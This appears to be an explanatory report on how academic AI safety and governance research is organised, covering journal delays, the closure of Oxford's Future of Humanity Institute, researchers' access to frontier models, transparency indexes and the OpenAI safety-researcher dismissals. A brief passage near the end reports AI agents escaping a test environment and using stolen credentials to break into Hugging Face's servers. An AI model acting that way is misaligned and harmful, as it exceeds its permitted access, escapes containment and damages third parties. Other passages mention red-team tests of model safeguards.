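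Students edit most law reviews, and authors usually submit to many at once. An author with an offer from one can ask a more prestigious review to decide quickly. Expert review is often optional. The University of Chicago Law Review's *Submissions to The Law Review*, for example, describes asking specialists for their opinion only occasionally. This makes it easier to publish on a subject with few specialists, but it also makes technical mistakes more likely to get through. The median submission in 2025 had 21,656 words, enough to explain both the technology and the law.

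An offer to publish an article may come quickly, but Vanderbilt Law School tells authors to expect publication roughly six to twelve months after acceptance.

Waiting times vary most among philosophy journals. Authors reported an average wait of 1.47 months at *Ergo* and 7.05 at *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly*. According to the American Philosophical Association's analysis, such reports are better for comparing journals than for estimating exact times, since nobody can check them and some journals attracted few responses.

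Conference papers suit questions that can be answered with a measurable result. Reviewers can readily judge a new test or a new attack on a model's safeguards by comparing its reported performance with that of earlier ones. They have much less to check in a proposal about who should run the test or what a government should do with the result. This fits the subjects that dominated the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample. But people who like building tests also tend to become computer scientists, so the conferences may have attracted people with these interests as much as they created the interests.

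### A study submitted in April 2026

Suppose a philosopher tests whether the best available AI models give consistent moral advice, and submits her study to the *Journal of Philosophy* in mid-April 2026. Authors who reported their experiences with the journal to APA Journal Surveys waited an average of 7.7 months for a response and 10.2 months for publication. If the second wait starts at acceptance and the editors accept her study without changes, it would appear about 18 months after she submitted it, based on those averages.

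| Date | The study | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | She submits it | A model completes the AI Security Institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time |
| Early December 2026 | She receives the first decision | OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and both have broken into the institute's hardest network |
| October 2027 | It appears | Developers have had ten more months to release new models |

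The first decision is more likely to be a rejection, which authors reported in 76% of cases. She could then immediately send the study to the *European Journal of Philosophy*, where APA Journal Surveys lists averages of 3.3 months to a decision and 6 months from acceptance to publication. She could expect a decision in March 2027 and, if the study was accepted, publication in September, a month sooner than if the first journal had accepted it.

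The delay matters much less if she argues that no court should let a machine pass sentence, however accurate it is, because a better model would not weaken her argument. But if she reports that models contradict themselves in a fifth of cases, a referee may reasonably ask her to repeat the test on newer models, and there may be even newer ones by the time she finishes. Slow journals therefore give researchers a reason to make general arguments about AI instead of measuring particular systems.

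### How researchers get round the delay

A *preprint*, a paper made public before peer review, avoids most of the wait. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein used one for *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), an article on catastrophic conflict between humans and AI. The article proposes giving AI systems some basic legal rights, such as the right to make contracts, so that they have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them.

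Barnett (2024) linked to the preprint in a forum post, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, on 3 August 2024. In March 2025, Salib (2025) announced that the *Virginia Law Review* would publish it. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, released that June, Filan (2025) interviewed him about the argument and about researching existential risk as a legal academic. The printed article came out in June 2026, some 22 months after the preprint and 15 after the announcement. Its abstract made a stronger claim than the 2024 version, which had described some human-level AI systems as likely to be "misaligned", meaning that they would pursue goals humans do not want. In the published abstract, such systems are expected to be misaligned "by default".

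The case is also evidence that untenured academics can write about catastrophe. Salib's article with Goldstein lists him as an assistant professor, and it appeared in one of the leading American law reviews. This may have been easier in law than in political science, where he would have needed referees who accepted the premise.

Preprints also let critics respond sooner, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell did to the case for evidence-based AI policy. But authors can change a preprint before a journal publishes it. The preprint that made this case called for a high evidentiary standard in a sentence its authors later removed, and people could have quoted that sentence to legislators before then.

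A workshop at a large conference is another quick route. Organisers usually review papers lightly and let authors publish a fuller version elsewhere, so a researcher can get comments within a few months. Hiring committees give workshop papers less weight than main conference papers, and may give a policy brief none. Yet a six-page brief is far more likely than a law review article to reach a legislator before a vote.

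### The cost of studying people

Some questions about AI safety need human participants, such as how much a model helps a beginner and whether a chatbot makes its users dependent. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues asked researchers why they do not do more of this work in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). They surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mostly through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and about 71% of those surveyed worked in universities.

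In every group, researchers valued studies of people more than their current practice suggests. Money was one obstacle. After losing a major grant, one interviewee could not run a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, presumably without counting salaries.

Several interviewees described pressure from supervisors or colleagues. One had mentors who opposed work with human participants. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about improving benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another, in a theoretical group, feared that colleagues would dismiss studies of people as "woman" research. In the survey, technical researchers favoured methods involving people less strongly than did researchers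 who study technology in its social setting.

The survey gives little support to the idea that career incentives are the main obstacle. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3. They rated the effect on publications at 1.0 and the effect on careers at 0.93, the lowest of the 12 obstacles.

This is the best direct evidence against the mechanism described above, but it is not decisive. Bo and colleagues asked about a method, not about frontier risk as a subject, and they recruited people already active in the field. Anyone who had stayed in a safer subject to get tenure would probably not have been at the conference. The 17 interviewees had volunteered and were likely to be sympathetic to human research, so their accounts show that supervisors sometimes discourage it, but not how often this happens.

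The interviewees also said that controlled trials of how much AI improves people's performance were a popular kind of human study. Interviews with trial participants might explain better than their scores why they trusted a model's bad advice, but some technical researchers considered qualitative evidence easier to manipulate.

### Universities, companies and government

In *Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025), seven researchers from universities, companies, a government agency and non-profit organisations compare their working lives in trust and safety, the field that deals with how people use the internet to harm others. The paper is an informed account based on their own experience, without interviews or surveys.

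Menking and colleagues write that universities reward original contributions to a discipline, and that committees judge these by measures such as publications, citations and grants. An academic project can take years. Company researchers usually have weeks or months, and managers judge their work by its effect on a product or on revenue. Government researchers often have to finish within the calendar year, and their work is considered successful if officials can use it. They also tend to start from a widely accepted goal. For example, they are more likely to test ways of protecting young people's mental health than to ask whether screen time is bad.

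The same differences would affect a study of whether warnings stop people from following an AI agent's dangerous advice. A doctoral student would need a finding that was new to psychology or computer science. A company researcher would need to know which warning to put in the next version, and a civil servant would need to know whether a law could require one. If all three found that a warning already in use worked well, the result would be useful to the civil servant, but the student might have trouble publishing it.

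### What a two-year contract allows

Researchers on temporary funding have even less time than those waiting for tenure. In spring 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative advertised for a postdoctoral researcher in AI and risk. TSG Lab lists the post as a two-year contract paying £49,119 to £58,265 a year, with applications due by 8 April. The researcher would lead research on the risks and social effects of advanced AI and work with policymakers and international organisations.

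If she started in September 2026, her contract would end in August 2028. In autumn 2027, many universities would advertise jobs for the following academic year, so she would want a paper accepted by then. At a journal that takes 7.7 months to give a first decision, she would have to submit by about February 2027, less than six months after she arrived.

She could compare companies' safety frameworks, write about liability or test models that anyone can download. She could not easily repeat the 2025 laboratory trial in biology, which took four people more than a year. She also could not learn much about whether California's SB 53 reduces serious incidents, because that would require several years of reports. She might help to design a long study, but someone else would probably publish the results.

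The contract also gives her reasons to write for policymakers. The advertised post includes policy work, and contacts in government could lead to a job there or at a think tank. If she wants such a job, a timely report on how to inspect data centres may help her more than a journal article. But she may not know whether a university or a policy employer will want her in 2028, and two years is not long enough to impress both.

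### The case for academic norms

Defenders of peer review can point to the errors it catches. Since June 2024, the *American Political Science Review* has checked the reproducibility of every article it accepts. Staff run the code behind quantitative papers to see whether it produces the published tables and figures, and they verify formal models (American Political Science Review, 2025). A government that relied on a preprint with a coding mistake could adopt the wrong rule.

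However, much of the waiting has nothing to do with such checks. The *American Political Science Review* received a record 1,711 submissions in 2024, and only just over half of the invitations its previous editors sent to reviewers were successful. Waiting for a referee does not make a manuscript more accurate. Some errors emerge only after publication. AJPS recently opened a channel for short articles that challenge its published findings, and it took a separate team to find out why so many people in the biology trial had failed.

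The defence of tenure is stronger. Menking and colleagues say that company researchers usually work under non-disclosure agreements and that employers discourage them from publishing unfavourable findings. Universities offer more protection for work on controversial subjects. A tenured professor can conclude that the danger a donor cares most about is exaggerated, or that a popular model is unsafe, without losing her salary. But she first has to spend years pleasing senior colleagues, and the postdoctoral researchers who do much of the centres' work may never get tenure.

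Disciplines also supply long-tested methods. A policy manager interviewed by Bo and colleagues called existing trials of people working with AI badly designed and poorly controlled. Psychologists and medical researchers know a good deal about running such trials, and a new field that ignored them would repeat old mistakes. The doctoral study also gives admissions committees some support, because students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce work of exceptional impact. But publications and citations partly measure how well a discipline receives someone's work, so they may undervalue research that mainly helps a regulator.

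### New journals and credit for policy work

New journals have made some of this easier. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which opened in 2022 and accepts papers all year. Its editors judge papers mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims and do not require them to beat earlier results, so a long catalogue of unsolved problems had a better chance there than at most conferences. In law, the faculty-edited *Journal of Free Speech Law* has published articles as little as two and a half months after receiving them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). A similar article submitted to a student-edited review that winter might not have appeared until the end of 2026 or later.

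British universities have a further reason to value policy work. The Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps to determine their public research funding, gave 25% of the marks in 2021 to impact outside academia. A department could earn these marks by submitting case studies showing that its research had changed a law or a company's practice. Publications still carried 60%, and the research behind each case study had to meet an academic standard. A department with 30 researchers needed only three case studies, so most of its staff did not need to contribute to that part of the score. The credit went to the department, so a researcher whose contract had ended might benefit very little.

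AI may now make publication records less useful to hiring committees. Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy*, report that submissions to AJPS rose by 19% in a year and that one scholar sent it six manuscripts in four months. They attribute much of the pressure to AI tools that make papers quicker to write. Since 4 November, AJPS has limited each person to three submissions in any 12 months, or four with permission. The editors know of no one in recent years who published more than three AJPS articles within 12 months, so they expect to lose very little good work.

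## Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit made AI risk, one of the institute's main subjects, a concern of governments. FHI had well-known researchers and a donor willing to pay for more, so its closure is a useful test of whether a university can house research on catastrophic risk. However, nearly all the evidence comes from former staff, and the faculty that hosted the institute has not given its own account.

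### From a three-year project to closure

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with enough money for three years. In the early years it could afford only three researchers besides him, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The institute's first major project was a study of human enhancement for the European Union.

Funding became much easier to find after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and in 2018 recommended awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* describes this as the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. FHI would receive £6 million up front and could claim the rest only if it could hire.

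| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy promises up to £13.4 million; a new faculty chair takes office |
| 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | The Governance of AI Program leaves Oxford |
| June 2022 | FHI has no more staff than in 2017 |
| January 2023 | The university suspends Bostrom |
| August 2023 | The university clears him, and he returns to work |
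| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

The freeze did so much damage because FHI depended on constant recruitment. It hired people for two or three years at a time because, according to Sandberg, dismissing anyone at the university was "basically impossible", and it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. At that rate, an institute with 40 people on such contracts that could no longer recruit would shrink to 12 within three years without dismissing anyone. FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions to the freeze, but too few to maintain its staff numbers.

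Fixed-term contracts also made the institute easy to close, because the faculty could let them run out. It could not have done this with permanent lecturers' contracts.

### Journal papers and "cool ideas"

FHI's staff blame a difference in values. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told the journalist Tom Ough for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the faculty's "currency" was widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom complained that the faculty would replace a retiring teacher of ancient philosophy with another, but he wanted to hire for whatever questions had become important.

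According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose main field was not philosophy. A philosophy faculty's caution about such appointments is understandable, since philosophers may not be able to judge a computer scientist's work and a computer scientist could not teach most of their courses. But FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the difficulty affected most of its work.

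The institute could produce conventional academic work when it had to. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, as well as five books, though he admits that researchers did some of this work mainly to meet grant requirements. As donors attached fewer conditions to their money, they had less pressure to publish in journals. Open Philanthropy's support gave researchers more freedom, but it removed one of their reasons to produce work that the faculty would value.

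Some insiders doubted the research itself. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, says that a good part of it was low quality and possibly harmful to people's understanding of global risk. A philosopher in the faculty could have reached the same view without being prejudiced against unusual subjects. There is no direct evidence that the faculty did, and the university's statement on the closure called FHI's contribution important.

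### Rules and relations with the university

Other former colleagues say that FHI made enemies unnecessarily. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its administrator before he moved to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty office had to deal with minor lapses by FHI staff. Ough reports that they used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, which left the faculty with a monthly bill.

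The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that this set the institute back administratively by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which staff say was badly received.

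Sandberg accepts part of the blame in FHI's final report. He writes that the institute did not invest enough in university politics and misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. He adds that it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions deserve some weight because they count against the people making them.

He still puts more of the blame on the faculty. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. Delays like this could stop a project altogether. During the first wave of Covid-19, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and found a donor willing to fund its expansion to the whole world. The university could not easily accept the money, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

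Both accounts could be true. Researchers who expect a form to take months will be tempted to avoid it, and their shortcuts then make more work for the administrators, who become even slower. Bostrom says the university told him it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, which is consistent with either account.

Money was available to address FHI's lack of capacity. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administration, which it sent through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. A second charity existed partly to support the institute, according to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*. But an outside charity cannot approve a university contract, so paying for more help would not remove the need for the university's approval.

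### The controversy over the director

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. He had claimed in the email that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology, in which he repudiated it and called it "disgusting". Some of his own staff thought the apology insensitive. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

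The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. FHI's association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor to related causes, cannot explain it either, because his business collapsed in late 2022, after the freeze had begun. Either could have influenced the faculty's decision in late 2023 not to renew the contracts. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had played a part and it told him it had not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted him.

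The suspension made it harder to save the institute. Bostrom could not contact his colleagues for about seven months, and when staff asked the university about FHI's future, it told them that this was a matter for the director.

### What remains unknown

In its statement, the university said only that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. The faculty chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with the same statement.

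Without the faculty's account, outsiders cannot know why it imposed the freeze, whether it offered conditions for lifting the freeze, or how much it objected to FHI's research as well as its conduct. Letters between the faculty and FHI from 2020 might answer these questions. Ough's history is the fullest independent one, but most of the people he quotes worked for FHI, and the magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor.

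Within four months of closing the institute, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with entirely new staff and more attention to classical philosophy. This is some evidence that the faculty objected more to the institute than to AI as a subject, although the new lab's approach was also closer to the faculty's own.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, is a closer comparison. It opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, including by reducing catastrophic risks. It shared a building with FHI from 2021 and also received money from Open Philanthropy, but it operated more like an ordinary academic department. Its philosophers published in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and it trained young economists who went on to Stanford, MIT and other universities.

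The Global Priorities Institute could hire when FHI could not. Its *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021) advertises a four-year post in the faculty during FHI's hiring freeze. The freeze therefore did not cover the whole faculty, and neither an unusual subject nor Open Philanthropy's money was enough to cause one. However, the post was for a philosopher, so the advertisement does not show that the faculty would have been equally willing to appoint a senior computer scientist.

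The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. When Ough wrote his history, it had seemed to prove that such a group could survive in the faculty if its work was conventional enough. Publishing in the right journals probably helped it recruit, but did not keep it open. Its closing statement lists its achievements but gives no reason for the closure, which could have been decided by the university, the donors or the researchers themselves. Open Philanthropy had recommended a further £2,395,000 for its running costs at some point after February 2023, so the donor had not abandoned it early on, but that money may have run out.

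### Other hosts

Before FHI closed, its senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department, leaving the university, and appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Some suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics, but Ough reports no proof of this.

| Group | Host | Position in late 2026 |
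|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Closed in 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Closed in 2025 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | None since 2021 | Open |
| AI Governance Initiative | Oxford Martin School | Open |
| CSER and the Leverhulme Centre | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity | Open |

The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Sandberg says had grown into FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021, the year after the freeze began. As an independent organisation, it could hire a lawyer or an engineer without philosophers' approval and accept a grant without waiting for a university office. But it gave up the standing of a university department and came to depend even more on donors.

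The AI Governance Initiative shares more aims with its host, the Oxford Martin School, than FHI did with its own. The School, which supported FHI until 2015, works across the university's faculties. Sandberg recalls that it expected researchers to explain how their work could change the world, which is roughly how FHI wanted to be judged. But the initiative is only three years old, and FHI lasted 15 years before the freeze, so it is too early to know whether the new arrangement will last.

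The clearest contrast on hiring is with Cambridge. CSER, which now shares an institute with the Leverhulme Centre, could appoint a historian as its director for five years, whereas FHI had found it almost impossible to make senior appointments from outside its host's discipline. Cambridge's centres also had different leaders and donors from FHI, so their host may not be the only reason they have lasted.

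Both groups that closed belonged to a single-discipline faculty, and none of the others did. This suggests that the type of faculty may matter, but both groups were in the same faculty, and nobody has explained why one of them closed. The evidence is stronger on how a host can end a centre. If the host controls every appointment and staff have short contracts, it can end the centre by stopping hiring, even if a donor has given millions. Founders of centres for this kind of research would benefit from settling who can appoint people from other disciplines, and who can block those appointments, before accepting money to pay for them.

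## Access to frontier models and ties to AI companies

A centre may be unable to examine the systems it studies, even if it can hire freely. Few universities could afford to build a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra, so their researchers depend on what companies sell, publish or agree to show them.

### What each level of access allows

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. A researcher with an ordinary account can rephrase the request a thousand times and count how often the chatbot answers, but she cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a separate filter blocks the answer. The company may also replace the model before another team can repeat her experiment. If the company publishes the model's parameters, she can run it without the filter, retrain it and examine its internals for the knowledge. She needs the training data to find out where the model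 learned it. Only the company's records would show whether its staff noticed the problem before release.

| Access | Questions a researcher can answer | What she still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often a model refuses, makes mistakes or treats groups differently | Why it does so; what it could do without safeguards |
| Open weights | How the model works inside; how easily users can remove its safeguards | What it learned from; how closed models work |
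| Training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions; whose private details it contains | How the developer judged the risks |
| Internal test results | What the developer knew before release | Whether the tests were sound, unless she can repeat them |
| Unreleased system | What a new model can do before the public gets it | Whatever the company holds back from the test |

Most academics work with the first two. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the main models of 13 companies. Five companies had released their model's parameters. Eight disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subjects of their training data. Four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, but only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat its tests.

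The four approaches to AI risk depend on access to different degrees. MIT's researchers can classify risks described in published work without access to a model, and a Harvard lawyer can learn much from contracts, court cases and an ordinary user account. An Oxford engineer who wants to verify how a company trained its model needs records that only the company has. She can design a verification method without them, but she cannot show that it works on a frontier model.

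### Scoring companies on disclosure

When Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models opened in 2021, it complained that outsiders could not properly examine the largest models. In October 2023, its researchers and colleagues at MIT and Princeton began scoring companies on how much they disclose. This needs no special access, because a company's failure to disclose something also counts as a result. Limited access was one reason for the scoring, but Wan and colleagues also want to influence companies and help governments write disclosure rules.

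The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use. Two researchers score each company independently and settle disagreements by discussion. The company can then correct the result or disclose more. In 2025 the researchers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions.

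One indicator covers *train-test overlap*, the share of a test that a model has already seen in training. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 70.5% of 1,000 public exam questions correctly, but 300 of the questions were in the training data. The model got 95% of those right and only 60% of the other 700. The 60% is a better guide to how it will do on new questions, but outsiders cannot calculate it without the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should publish the overlap, the training data or both whenever they report results on a public test. None of the 13 companies earned the point for this indicator, which requires measuring the overlap and disclosing it.

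| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Changes in method explain part of the rise and fall. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. For 2025 the researchers made the index stricter and kept only nine indicators unchanged. They also had to write six of the reports themselves, and these scored about half as high as the companies' own. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

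Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

The total can also mislead because every indicator counts equally. All 13 companies earned a point for publishing their terms of use, though a safety researcher learns much less from those than from a risk test she can repeat. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model. Lambert (2023) criticised the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, within days of its release, and later reviewed the indicators for the 2025 edition.

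### The AI Agent Index

Stephen Casper and Noam Kolt led a similar project on AI agents. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers published plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety. The second, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer agents in more depth, with 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code.

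For example, the researchers looked for *sandboxing*, which means running an agent in an isolated environment so that its mistakes cannot damage the rest of a computer. They read the developer's documents and described the protection. If they found no public information, they entered "None found". If they could confirm that the agent had no sandboxing, they entered "None". The two are easy to confuse, but an agent marked "None found" may be well protected.

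Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%). They found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. This is a serious gap because nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and a test of the model alone may miss what the model can do with access to a user's email and passwords.

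The index gives no overall score, and its researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded and only four sent substantive comments.

### Legal protection for outside testers

In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT, with colleagues including Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, proposed a *safe harbor* for researchers who attack models in good faith to find their flaws. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they followed agreed rules for testing models and reporting flaws. Companies could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualifies.

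The second promise matters because a company can end a study by closing an account, without going to court. Companies can reasonably object that a criminal could pose as a researcher. Independent approval would reduce this risk, but it would also slow testers down and might exclude people without a university post.

The 2025 transparency index has an indicator for safe harbor, but it only covers whether a company discloses its policy on legal action, not whether the policy protects anyone. California left safe harbor protection out of SB 53, so researchers there still depend largely on each company's promises.

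### What companies pay for

Companies also support university research directly. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, partly funded by philanthropists. The fund was mainly meant to support new ways of evaluating frontier models and finding their dangerous abilities. The companies and their partners chose this broad subject, and applicants proposed the methods. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until the Forum took over in 2025. A researcher whose findings reflected badly on a member company would now have to apply to that company's industry association for another grant from the fund.

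Google signed a multi-year research agreement with Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI in 2024 and gave the centre a grant. The announced subjects include responsible AI, robotics, health care and climate change, which are broad enough to cover much of what the centre's researchers might have done anyway. Only the contract can show who picks the projects and who may delay a paper. Contracts between universities and companies commonly give the sponsor some weeks to read a draft and ask for confidential information to be removed, but don't let it veto the conclusions.

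Free credits for using a model leave researchers more choice, since a company that provides them need not supervise the project. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed giving credits to outside researchers. Credits make large experiments affordable, but they normally give researchers the same access as paying customers. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone *specialised access*, meaning more than ordinary customers get, and roughly how many people had it.

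Professors with joint appointments divide their time between a university and a company. They may see unreleased models and internal results, but their company contracts usually restrict what they can publish about them. Other academics have business interests. For example, Percy Liang, who directs the Stanford centre behind the transparency index, co-founded the company Together AI in 2022.

### Departures and public computing

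Many AI researchers leave universities for companies. According to Stanford's AI Index, a little over 40% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies in 2011, and about the same share stayed in academia. By 2022, 71% went to companies and 20% stayed in academia. These figures cover all of AI, so they do not show how many governance researchers leave or whether they do so for access, pay or something else. Kevin Klyman, one of the leading researchers on the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. His colleagues report that he stopped working on the index when he joined, after the scores were final, and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

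In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) conclude that universities cannot compete with companies at the frontier. They want universities to concentrate on judging the quality of research, tracking where knowledge comes from and acting as a counterweight to private interests. The two indexes are close to this role. But Chesterman and Loy warn that secrecy makes it harder for universities to question or reproduce companies' work, so the new role would have some of the same problems as the old one.

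Governments have tried to help by paying for computers. In January 2024 the United States opened a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which lets researchers apply for computing time. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, so this public scheme relies partly on industry. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the machine would need about 17 months for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. It is much better suited to studying open models, which takes far less computing power. Public computers do not give researchers access to closed models' parameters or companies' internal records.

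### Whether company ties compromise the research

The best argument for working with companies is that outsiders often do not know what to ask. In 2020, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge joined OpenAI staff and others in writing a report on how developers could let outsiders verify their claims, a subject that Oxford and Cambridge researchers have studied ever since. After companies saw their initial scores on the transparency index in 2025, they clarified or updated an average of about 19 disclosures each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Without those exchanges, the index would have made some companies look more secretive than they were.

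Critics can answer that a company does not need a veto to influence research. If it funds ten laboratories and renews all the grants except the one to a laboratory that caused trouble, the other nine will notice. Similarly, a researcher who publishes a result that embarrasses the company may not get early access to its next model.

Stanford HAI, which houses the transparency index, has partnerships with Google and IBM. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Google scored 41, but two companies are too few to show whether the partnerships affected the scores. Wan and colleagues say the partnerships had no effect, and they publish the companies' reports so that readers can check. They also list their own company ties, and four of the eight have had none with the companies they scored. Their decision to make the index stricter, at the risk of annoying companies whose cooperation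 they needed, is better evidence of independence than these declarations.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned employees who talk to outside evaluators. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. When US congressman Greg Casar asked for logs of the incidents, OpenAI publicly cited assessments by METR and another outside group, Redwood Research. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs.

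OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October, there were reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) sets out the accounts both sides gave a week later.

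| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They put safety before the company's near-term interests, in Balesni's view | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information |
| Contact with outsiders | Korbak says he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |
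| Care with information | Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material | An internal investigation found violations |
| Effect on other staff | Employees may now be afraid to disagree or consult outsiders | The work requires "a high degree of trust" |

In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the working norms of the time, under which OpenAI encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni was also involved.

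The two accounts differ more on motive than on conduct. Korbak could have been doing his job by talking to METR and still have told it something a written policy prohibited him from sharing. The policy, the messages and the findings of OpenAI's investigation could settle this, but OpenAI did not say publicly which information the three dismissed employees had mishandled. The dismissals came after METR's report, so they did not prevent its publication.

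The dispute is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes criticism, but good evidence that outside evaluation can depend on a few employees who are unsure what they may say. A clear written rule about what staff can share with evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and the employees. University researchers would also benefit, since many of them learn about unreleased systems from talking to company employees. If those employees become more cautious, researchers may lose useful information even if no company formally refuses them access.
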